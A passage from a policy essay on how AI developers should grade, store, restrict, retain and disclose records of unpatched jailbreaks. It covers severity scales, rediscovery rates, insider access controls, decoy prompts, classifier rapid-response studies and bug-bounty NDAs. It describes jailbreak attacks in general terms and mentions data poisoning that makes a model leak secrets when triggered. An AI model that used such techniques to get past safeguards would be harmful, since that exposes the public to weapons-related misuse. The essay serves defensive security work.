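Anthropic compares its scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article by a specialist in managing software flaws, treats the comparison as a reason for caution as well as approval. CVSS gave the software industry a common language, but companies and the US government then used it to decide what to repair first. It does this badly because a score doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw or whether the affected machine is reachable. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal bodies with a different decision method.

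The article's main criticism of the jailbreak scale is similarly that its four axes leave out what the jailbroken model can reach. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is serious in a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. This objection is strong for a business deciding how to deploy a model, but weaker for a developer guarding its records. The developer cannot know which customers a thief will target, so it would have to assume one of the more exposed ones.

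The article also objects that the companies whose models are being rated would own the scale. Its author has an interest in the question, having helped to found a rival, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System run by the security non-profit OWASP. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the same difficulty from the side of outside testers. They say developers listen to testers' reports, then dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to fix them. A low rating spares a company some pressure from governments and customers. If the same rating also determined how closely the company guarded the record, a company that scored low to avoid that pressure would also protect the record less. A shared scale would at least make disputes over severity more specific, since the two sides would have to say which axis they disagreed about.

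The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, later proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (November 2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the framework uses capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes.

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models that Mozilla launched, uses a formula instead. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10:

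score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × danger of the output)

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The first three are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works. A jailbreak that works on one vendor out of five and one model out of 31, but on every subject and with the most dangerous output possible, scores about 6.5. One that also works on every vendor and model scores 10. Up to four points depend on whether a technique carries over from one company's models to another's, which the CJS scale ignores. However, the formula has no term for how widely known the technique is, so a leak would not change the score.

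### The MLCommons release test

In October 2026 Maple and colleagues published a test for a different decision, namely which of its materials MLCommons, the engineering consortium behind their benchmark, should release. They weigh how severe a weakness is, whether it works on other models, how easily its use can be scaled up, how readily it can be patched and what it might lead to later. They also distinguish information that only documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. For example, a statement that role-play attacks often succeed would only document a weakness, while a reusable role-play template would make it materially easier to exploit.

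| Consideration | CJS scale | MLCommons test | 0DIN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over what attackers already have | Main axis | Yes, as effort, expertise or resources saved | No |
| Works on several companies' models | No | Yes | Yes, 40% of the score |
| Hard to patch | Possible reason to raise the level | Yes | No |
| Technique already known or easy to find | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | A judgement, with no number | Score from 0 to 10 |

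For stored records, patchability probably deserves more weight than the CJS scale gives it. A record of a jailbreak that the developer cannot block this year will be worth stealing for far longer than a record of one it can block this week. Yet the two jailbreaks may get the same total, and the assessor can leave them at the same level.

The CJS scale does not extend to biology, where the MLCommons approach is more useful. For each type of harm, Maple and colleagues considered how severe, large and reversible it would be, whether the content has any lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or materials. A leaked answer adds little if attackers already know what to do but can't get the ingredients, but it may remove the main obstacle if they lack the knowledge. Maple and colleagues placed weapons of mass harm among the cases where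 attackers lack knowledge, and they expect never to publish results for these weapons in more detail than an average across all the models tested.

MLCommons did not always withhold more when the danger was high. It gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny because such content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts told it that results for each model would help organisations that respond to this abuse. MLCommons now expects to publish those results once it can attach margins of error.

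Maple and colleagues judged every item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm, because nobody can take back a published result. A leak is just as permanent, so the same rule seems right for deciding whether a record needs strong protection. It works less well for deciding which weakness to fix first. Almost any jailbreak that helps with biological weapons has a catastrophic worst case, so the rule would give them all the same top priority. To decide which to fix first, the developer also needs to estimate how likely the harm is, which depends heavily on what attackers could find without its help.

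### Rediscovery

Keeping a record secret protects users less when other people often find the same weakness independently, because attackers will soon have the technique anyway. In that case, the developer gains more by fixing the weakness quickly. If rediscovery is rare, a well-kept secret can protect users for years.

Two studies from 2017 measured how often software flaws are rediscovered. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND obtained data on more than 200 exploits from a private group that had kept them secret, and compared them with flaws that had become public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile, and an exploit stayed usable for 6.9 years on average. For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, drawn largely from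 the public records of programs such as Firefox, Chrome and Android. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Chrome, the figure was about 13% within 60 days.

The two studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if the second finder made the flaw public, so a rival spy agency that found it and kept quiet would not appear in their data. Their figure therefore probably understates how often someone else finds a flaw. The exploits they studied also came from skilled people who had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports in popular programs, where bounties attract many hunters who use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws. Their figure covers flaws that people find and report, which may be easier to find than those a spy agency would hoard.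 Both studies predate AI tools that search code for flaws, and these tools have probably made rediscovery more common.

No one appears to have published a comparable rate for jailbreaks. Developers could estimate one by counting duplicates among the reports submitted to their bug bounties, much as Herr and colleagues did for software. Outsiders have instead measured how hard it is to find at least one jailbreak. That is arguably more relevant, since an attacker doesn't need the exact jailbreak in the developer's files if another achieves the same result.

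Models differ enormously on this measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs at least 240 times as much for the two strongest models as for Grok 4.5. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would reach an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may close the account long before the fiftieth. Gray Swan also draws its attacks from public competitions, so a beginner would probably do worse. A single success may also be narrow, which would make it worth much less than a universal jailbreak.

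Secrecy therefore helps most for the best-defended models. Someone who steals a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 saves about $58. Stealing one for a model that resisted every attack in FAR.AI's pools could save months of expert work, and the thief may not have been able to produce it at all. The value of secrecy also depends on who the thief is. A well-funded state team might find an equivalent technique by itself, so a leak to that team changes little, but the same leak to a beginner could change a great deal.

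### A worked estimate

In the long run, the average number of live records a developer holds equals the rate at which new ones arrive times the average time each one stays live. This is an instance of Little's law, a result from the study of queues. In a hypothetical example, if testers report 12 severe new jailbreaks a month and the developer takes two months to fix each one, it will hold an average of 12 × 2 = 24 live records. The law applies only if the developer keeps up; if reports arrive faster than staff can deal with them, the number of live records keeps growing.

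Faster fixing reduces the number of live records and shortens the time a stolen one stays useful. If each fix takes exactly two months, a record stolen at a random moment stays useful for one more month on average. Multiplying the number of live records by the average time left gives the total use, in record-months, that a thief could get from the whole store.

| Time to fix | Live records | Average time left when stolen | Total, in record-months |
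|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 24 | 1 month | 24 |
| 1 month | 12 | 2 weeks | 6 |
| 2 weeks | 6 | 1 week | 1.5 |

Halving the time to fix cuts the total to a quarter if every fix takes equally long, but patches for jailbreaks are often partial. Suppose the developer fixes nine of each month's 12 findings in two months, but the other three keep working until it retires the model a year later. The store then holds 9 × 2 + 3 × 12 = 54 live records. The quick fixes account for 18 record-months and the other weaknesses for 216, or 92% of the total. The Mozilla theft was similar, with the three slowest repairs accounting for at least three-quarters of the total time that the ten live flaws stayed open. A developer in this position would do better to work on the few weaknesses it has no good way to fix, and to keep those records under the tightest control in the meantime, because speeding up routine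 repairs would gain it little.

A company that rushes every fix may also end up with a model that refuses a lot of legitimate work. Within three weeks of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flagged harmless coding requests more often than before.

The harm that one leak adds is the product of three things:

added harm = chance the weakness still works × chance attackers would not have found it anyway × harm if they use it

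Suppose a weakness has an 80% chance of still working when the thief tries it, and would then cause 100 units of harm. Over two months, the RAND rate implies about a 1% chance of rediscovery, so the theft adds 0.80 × 0.99 × 100, or about 79 units of harm. The Chrome rate of 13% gives about 70, so the disagreement between the two software studies makes little difference over so short a period. But if the model is so weak that attackers have a 95% chance of finding an equivalent jailbreak, the added harm falls to 4 units. The chance of rediscovery can therefore reduce the added harm almost to nothing for jailbreaks, but no one has published a rediscovery rate for them.

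The chance that a weakness still works is easier to check, because the developer can rerun the prompt. This chance varies a lot between companies. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For a developer like that, the chance is close to 100% even for old records. Once a technique is public, though, keeping the record secret does little to protect the model.

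Harm is the least certain part of the estimate. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much harm a capable attacker would do with a jailbreak, and reasonable guesses could differ by a factor of a thousand. An average also hides the worst outcomes, which are the reason for guarding these records. The developer also can't multiply the harm of one leaked record by 24 to get the harm of losing the whole store. One universal jailbreak already gives a thief most of what the model can do, so a second adds little until the developer patches the first. A thief with two dozen could keep switching to another for as long as some still worked.

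## Who inside a company should be able to read the records, and how should they be stored?

Somebody has to read the record of a weakness for the developer to repair it, but the insiders at HackerOne and Trenchant took material that their jobs allowed them to open. The developer therefore has to decide how few people can handle the repair and how much of each record each person needs. For a typical jailbreak, half a dozen people are probably enough, and only one or two of them need to see the harmful answer.

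### Counting the readers

Few AI companies have published their rules on internal secrecy. Conjecture, a start-up working on AI safety, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues wrote in their 2023 review, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, that they knew of no similar policy from any other major lab.

Conjecture sorts its projects into three levels. Staff may discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, a private project only with named groups, and a public project with anyone. To add someone to a secret project's list, a member asks the project's leader and then gives everyone on the list a chance to object. An appointed coordinator settles disputes and can veto the addition.

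Keeping the list of people who can read the records short makes a leak less likely. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, and people leak independently, the probability that all of them keep it is *p*ⁿ. For 30 people, Conjecture calculates 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable and 4% if each is 90% reliable. For six people, the same formula gives 94%, 74% and 53%. Six people who are each 95% reliable therefore protect a secret about as well as 30 who are each 99% reliable, and shortening a list is easier than finding more trustworthy staff. Real leaks are not independent, since one compromised server can expose everybody's access, but a shorter list also helps in that case.

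Conjecture wrote its policy for discoveries that speed up AI progress. It does not cover jailbreaks, and two of its rules would suit them badly. Staff are to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, but an engineer fixing a jailbreak needs the exact text. The coordinator, who was also the head of the company, has access to every secret. Staff therefore know whom to consult, but a spy would only have to bribe or hack that one person, and at Trenchant the thief became the general manager. Giving one person full access made sense for Conjecture, which says its policy aims to prevent accidental leaks and not to withstand spies. An AI developer could instead appoint a custodian who decides who gets access but has no key to the contents.

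The main objection to short access lists is that they slow down safety work. Conjecture concedes much of this, saying that researchers do better when they can question many colleagues and that nearly all ideas are valuable mainly because they prompt others. Wasil and colleagues add that secrecy can shut out the people who would have spotted a flaw. If few people can read the records of jailbreaks, two testers may each spend a week finding the same technique, or an engineer may reintroduce a weakness in the next model because nobody told her the last one had it.

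This objection is much stronger for methods than for harmful answers. The classifier team learns almost nothing from a biological answer, while a short note on the type of technique could save them days. The developer could circulate such notes widely and keep the prompts and answers restricted. The notes would have to stay vague, though, because an attacker who knows which techniques work together can skip most of the search, as FAR.AI's tests showed.

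Secrecy is also hard on the people who keep it. Conjecture expects isolated or stressed employees to be more likely to leak, and it considered never assigning anyone only to secret work. If a developer rotates its staff for this reason, more people will read the records.

### What safety frameworks protect

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, discusses theft mainly in terms of model weights. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends internal compartments, controls or monitoring strong enough to stop any employee, including the chief executive, from bypassing the rules on using those models. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. These logs might expose an employee who was copying jailbreaks. But if they also recorded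 the tests used to find weaknesses, they would become a second store of weakness records that a different group of people could read.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that its internal version contains "information that could enable threat actors", and that the public version leaves out some of the detail.

The research institute RAND has come closer to a set of rules for such material. In 2024 it published five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on 20 experts in AI and security to extend the levels to know-how, meaning techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. This definition includes prompting methods and the software around a model, so it covers elicitation set-ups. It does not clearly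 cover jailbreaks, since they don't improve a system, but protecting them poses the same practical problem. A company can confine weights to guarded servers, whereas know-how spreads through documents, screens and conversations. Shorter ideas are harder to protect because one person can memorise them.

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | Added measures that suit weakness records |
|---|---|---|
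| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Private copies of models for internal testing |
| 2 | One professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing by need; limits on use as training data |
| 3 | Ten professionals with $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments; temporary access; no removable drives |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year and $10 million | Two-person access; separate encryption keys; isolated networks; copies that expire; traceable variants |
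| 5 | A thousand specialists with years and $1 billion | Staff confined to one compartment; no remote work |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company choose its levels, and suggest that one might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. That gap looks too wide for records of universal jailbreaks that still work. A thief who cannot reach the weights could steal a jailbreak instead and get much of the same help from the model through an ordinary account. This loss is smaller than the loss of the weights, because the developer can eventually patch the jailbreak and close the account but has no such control over stolen weights. Still, expensive protection for the weights achieves little if a thief can use the model anyway by stealing a poorly guarded file.

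Levels 1 and 2 impose little burden, level 3 causes noticeable friction, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how a whole company works. The experts broadly agreed about these effects but disagreed about whether the extra security justified them. Weakness records should be easier to protect than know-how in general, because only a few teams write or use them, while most researchers at an AI company use its know-how every day. The developer could therefore apply level 4 measures to those teams alone.

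### One record, from discovery to closure

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak that gets a publicly available model to give biological weapons advice, and nobody yet knows how to block it. She works on a separate network with no email, chat or ports for portable drives. She files the finding under a number, because a descriptive title would show up in calendars and progress reports. The record is restricted from the moment she creates it, much as American law treated nuclear information as "born secret" from 1946. Her working copy expires the next day.

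The filing system splits the record into the method, the prompt and the harmful answer, and encrypts each with a different key. Until the weakness is patched, this gives limited protection, because anyone with the prompt can get a fresh answer from the model. It does stop the biologist who checks the answer from learning a technique that would also work for cyberattacks. The split matters more after the patch, when the prompt no longer works but the saved answer is still as dangerous. Splitting the record makes some extra work for the tester and occasionally confuses engineers who have to match up the parts.

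Next, an assessor grades the technique and a biology specialist grades the answer. The developer must then choose between one compartment per model and one per type of hazard. Neither fits the whole record, because a universal jailbreak can work for several hazards and sometimes on several models. It seems better to sort the answers by hazard, since only a biologist can judge a biological answer, and the prompts by model, since each model has its own safeguard team. Conjecture warns against giving each idea its own compartment, because people find it harder to keep track of a hundred secrets than one.

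Three engineers then receive the method and the prompt for as long as the repair takes. Each time someone opens a file, the system records it in a log that nobody can alter, so an administrator cannot hide a theft. The people who check the log should not report to anyone whose access it records, because Trenchant put the thief in charge of the investigator. Logs are more useful for tracing a theft than for detecting one. The HackerOne employee's log entries looked normal and became useful only after a customer complained. Checking the log also takes staff time, and engineers who open fifty records in a busy week will set off false alarms.

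Engineers may want to copy hundreds of older records onto a large computing cluster to train a classifier. Two people who did not make the request must approve any bulk copy. This stops a lone insider from copying all the records, although it can't stop someone from photographing a screen. The requirement also causes delays at night and on weekends, when a repair may be urgent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require two people for any access to the most sensitive material. That rule would probably turn approval into a formality for records that engineers use daily, so the developer might reserve it for universal jailbreaks that have no fix.

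Keeping the records off the company network makes them harder to hack, though the air gap at Trenchant did not stop an insider with a portable drive. It also makes retesting harder, because somebody has to run the old prompts against the current model, which is outside the isolated network. The developer can install a copy of the model and its classifiers inside that network, but this requires dedicated hardware. Results there may also differ from those on the live service, which has account checks and monitoring as well.

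The store also contains decoys. RAND suggests giving each reader a slightly different copy of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. This is awkward for jailbreaks because a small change in wording can stop a prompt from working. A developer that hosts its own model can instead file invented jailbreaks that do not work, and set the live service to raise an alarm if a customer ever sends one. A stranger who types an invented passage word for word almost certainly did not find it independently, so the alarm would settle whether the prompt came from the store, which Microsoft's study could not do for its stolen bugs. A careful thief could avoid the alarm by rewording everything or by trying the prompts on another company's model. The developer must also keep a secret list of the decoys so that engineers don't waste time on them.

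After about three weeks, the new classifier blocks the jailbreak and its close variants. By then six people have opened some part of the record, but only the tester has seen all of it.

| Stage | Method | Prompt | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (day 1) | Tester | Tester | Tester |
| Grading (days 2–3) | Assessor | Assessor | Biology specialist |
| Repair (days 4–20) | Three engineers | Three engineers | Nobody |
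| Retesting (from day 21) | Nobody | Automated test | Nobody; the test reports only pass or fail |
| After closure | Safeguard staff, as a general note | Archive that two people must open together | Deleted |

### How few examples a defender needs

Safeguard teams have good reason to want wide access to the records, because they learn from past attacks. But several experiments suggest that they can learn a great deal from very few attacks.

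*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defender could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. For each of six known techniques, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the example aimed at other harmful requests, and the team trained a classifier on the imitations along with harmless queries. This cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the classifier had never seen by a factor of more than 15. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless queries than before. Adding imitations helped far more than using a better model to write them.

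That laboratory test used published techniques against models that are now old. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed why a classifier needs such updates. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests when they were disguised in one unfamiliar way. The paper's own system flags prompts that look unlike its training data and updates itself on them. It typically reached its best performance on a new attack after two updates, although the slowest case took 38.

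The strongest evidence comes from a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers, described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). When a new threat gets through, staff write a description of it and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. AI agents then write about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless, and retrain the classifier. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats.

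Ming and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. For one new category of harmful content, the score rose from 22 to 99. The classifier also scored between 92 and 97 on separate reproductions of three published attacks, so it had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own examples. Yang and colleagues' system did worse on the same threats and never reacted to two of the six, because the messages looked ordinary. But Sangfor's process failed twice on an attack in a less common language, and it handles only single exchanges, whereas some jailbreaks develop over a long conversation.

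These results weaken the case for letting a whole safeguard team browse the archive. If one to thirty examples are enough, a few engineers can retrieve them and software can do most of the remaining work. But the same methods create new files that need protection. Peng and colleagues turned one jailbreak into a thousand imitations. Sangfor's agents discard many easy samples but keep every one that the current classifier gets wrong. Until an updated classifier goes live, the harmful samples among those errors are messages known to get past the one in use. A developer that locks up the original record but leaves the training set on an ordinary server exposes the file that is more useful to an attacker.

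### Keeping or deleting

Developers keep old records partly to retest new models. Sangfor's classifier depends on old examples more directly, because the company trains a new one from scratch for every update, using all the samples it has kept. By the sixth update, the score on the first threat had barely changed.

However, a developer does not have to keep everything. In two trials, Ming and colleagues kept 2,740 and 2,235 of the 4,000 new samples, chosen mainly because they were difficult for the old classifier, and the results were about as good as with the full set. When they kept only the difficult samples, the score fell by eight or nine points. So it may be safe to delete a third or more of such a file if someone carefully selects which samples to keep. A developer could also store safety rules derived from attacks instead of the attacks themselves. The defence in *A Self-Evolving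 Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) starts with an empty memory and adds such rules as it meets attacks. A thief would gain less from a list of rules than from working prompts, although gaps in the list might suggest where to attack.

The law can also prevent deletion. An American company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant documents, and California requires AI developers to keep, for five years, whatever they redact from certain published safety documents. Under either duty, the developer can move the material out of engineers' reach, into an encrypted archive controlled by its lawyers, and destroy the key when the duty ends.

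Customer conversations are a separate problem because some contain successful jailbreaks that nobody has noticed. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the change "carries real costs for us with customers" but lets the company study and block jailbreaks. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that the rule also covers Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability. Etay Maor, a security executive, told the magazine that regulated businesses need to know exactly what Anthropic keeps before they use the models for sensitive work.

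A 30-day store of conversations also contains unlabelled records of weaknesses. If attackers succeeded five times a day, it would hold about 150 successful attacks at any moment, including the harmful answers. Access to the conversations therefore needs the same limits as access to the weakness records, even though most conversations are harmless. Keeping conversations longer would help investigators trace slow attacks, which is the lesson of F5's expired logs, but it would also enlarge the store and expose more of customers' private business. Thirty days seems a reasonable compromise if staff can copy a suspicious exchange into the protected store before it expires.

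The three parts of a record should therefore be kept for different periods. The company can delete the harmful answer once the specialist has graded it, unless the law requires keeping it. The prompt is worth keeping for as long as the company releases models that might share the weakness. The general note on the method can be kept indefinitely, since it is the least dangerous part and the one new staff will need.

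### Training data and internal AI assistants

Weakness records can also leak through the developer's own models. If an engineer pastes a jailbreak and its answer into a support ticket, and the company later trains its chatbot on old tickets, the chatbot might repeat the answer to a customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place control over training data at level 2, among the cheap measures. Banning the records from all training would be self-defeating, because safeguard training needs the text of the attacks. But the developer can train the chatbot on the prompt followed by a refusal, leaving out the harmful answer. Training a classifier that returns only a score is safer still, because it can't repeat the text it was trained on. To catch stray copies, the developer can put a unique string of characters in every record and set its training software to reject any file that contains it, as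 some makers of AI benchmarks ask developers to do. This would still miss excerpts copied without the string.

Internal AI assistants are harder to control. A coding assistant is most useful when it can search all of a company's files, but it may then show an employee restricted material that they couldn't have opened directly. Even an employee who means no harm might be shown a jailbreak after asking why the classifier changed last week. Security staff at leading AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that this is a growing concern.

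An outsider who takes over an AI assistant can reach everything the assistant can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that an attacker could tamper with a model's training data so that the model collects or leaks secrets when triggered.

The simplest protection is to keep the store out of the assistant's search index and to give the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also rule out coding assistants that send data to an outside company. Sangfor's process would be hard to run under that rule, because its agents use three models from other developers to write training samples. One of them, GPT-5, runs only on outside servers, so details of unpatched weaknesses presumably left Sangfor's network. A leading AI developer can avoid this by running its own model inside the isolated store, but it then also has to protect that model's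 conversation history, which will contain every prompt the engineers showed it.

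## What secrecy should bind outside researchers who find weaknesses?

Outside researchers supply many of a developer's records of unpatched weaknesses, through bug bounties and unprompted reports, and they often keep their notes. A developer can restrict access to its own store but has no control over those notes, so its protection against leaks depends partly on the terms researchers agree to. Loose terms may let a working jailbreak reach the internet, but strict terms drive some researchers away, and the developer then has no agreement with them.

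### The routes open today

OpenAI pays for biological jailbreaks through a private programme. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which under the April terms covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. OpenAI also runs a public bounty for safety problems, but at its launch in March, OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks and pointed researchers to its private campaigns.

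Anthropic treats weapons-related jailbreaks similarly. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a programme that challenged researchers to find universal jailbreaks in classifiers it had not yet deployed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

Anthropic's terms for cyber jailbreaks are much looser. After the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, though Anthropic pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference in terms better than the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, but the harms also differ, because a software maker can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, while nobody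 can take back instructions for a weapon once the model has given them.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google accepts some prompt-based attacks but sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's product and found that they could complain about a particular answer but not describe a jailbreak method.

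| Route | Who can report a jailbreak | What the researcher may publish | Telling other affected developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological | Accepted applicants | Nothing that the NDA covers | Unclear |
| Anthropic, weapons-related | Accepted applicants | Nothing without consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Anyone | The finding, once the two sides agree on timing | Allowed |
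| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Nobody, through these programmes | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |

### The case against permanent silence

Of these terms, the requirement to stay silent after a fix is the hardest to defend. General descriptions of fixed weaknesses give attackers little help, but they could show customers and governments how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements now protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

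The agreements may also stop a warning from reaching other companies. Suppose a bounty hunter finds that her prompt works on two developers' models. She has signed an agreement with the first, and its wording leaves it unclear whether she may tell the second. The second developer's model could then stay open to an attack that the first has already blocked. Anthropic has solved this problem for ordinary software flaws. Under the May 2026 policy for its security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other organisations.

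In the weapons-related bounties, the company also grades each finding itself, and researchers cannot see the criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to include the decision in its published statistics. Anthropic's draft severity scale makes the criteria public for cyber jailbreaks, but the company still grades the findings itself.

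Some companies may ignore reports because they fear that a written record could help a plaintiff. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that liability may explain such silences, and note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated. This is weak evidence about any single case, since an overworked safety team would also fail to reply. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence, because the sender still has a dated copy of the email.

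Strict terms can cause leaks. People who refuse to sign, or whom the company turns down, have not promised secrecy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent even if OpenAI rejected their entries. Some professionals won't sign either. The security firm VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out any programme that forbids publication. Researchers could also sell their jailbreaks. Anthropic has linked this danger to the lack of well-paid, legitimate channels.

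### What still has to stay secret

Circulating a working prompt for a weapons-related jailbreak is still unsafe, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not suggest otherwise. Their proposed NDA would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. It would let researchers warn governments and other affected developers in private, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. So the two sides disagree less than the argument about "silencing" makes it seem.

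Developers can reasonably object even to general descriptions. Jailbreaks are often only partly patched, so a careless summary of one could still help an attacker, especially if it named techniques that work well together.

An NDA also offers limited protection. It gives a researcher a reason not to talk, but it does not encrypt her laptop or bind a thief who steals it. Suppose 40 outsiders each hold a different working universal jailbreak, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of losing it through a hacked account or a stolen device. The chance that at least one gets out within the year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

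Developers could reduce this risk by lending researchers an encrypted workspace where copies expire. Many testers rely on their own tools and would find this inconvenient. They would also lose some independence, because a tester who keeps nothing cannot check the fix. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sometimes withholds a few of its attack prompts so that it can later test whether a fix works beyond the examples it disclosed. A reasonable compromise would let researchers keep a small encrypted set of prompts for retesting and require them to delete the harmful answers once someone has graded them.

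### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model's safeguards can itself break the developer's rules, so some researchers never get to discuss secrecy terms. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or any chance to appeal. Some researchers were unsure what they were allowed to publish and shared findings only with close contacts. This is bad for security, because there is no record of who has seen a jailbreak shared this way, and the developer doesn't know it has something to fix.

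Their remedy was a safe harbour, under which companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith or suspend their accounts. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard legal version for AI that covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Each company chooses whether to adopt it. Adopting it does not widen the range of reports a company accepts, so a company could display HackerOne's badge and still refuse reports of jailbreaks.

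Researchers' protection also depends on who judges good faith. HackerOne advises companies not to decide this alone or withdraw protection afterwards. Yet in its security bounty, Anthropic limits its promise not to sue to researchers who have acted in good faith "in our sole determination". Criminal charges are a separate risk. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, and CyberScoop reports that HackerOne has pressed the department to explain how this applies to AI.

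Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is riskier than promising not to sue them. If a developer exempted certain accounts, an attacker who stole one could keep trying jailbreaks without being cut off. The group that gained access to Mythos used a contractor's credentials. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose either having trusted universities and non-profits vouch for accounts or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. For weapons-related testing, the appeal seems safer because the developer can still suspend a suspicious account and correct any mistake later.

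A developer could also offer safe harbour only to researchers who store their findings securely, a condition that would apply even to those who refuse to sign an NDA. HackerOne warns that such conditions leave researchers unsure whether the protection covers work they did before accepting them. A short public rule, such as "encrypt what you find and send it only to affected developers", would prevent much of that doubt.

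### Coordinated disclosure in software

After a long dispute over the same question, software companies and researchers settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected company first and publishes once the flaw is fixed or an agreed embargo ends. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between. If its staff decide to take up a researcher's report, they contact the company, help it develop and test a patch, and help warn the makers of other products that contain the flaw.

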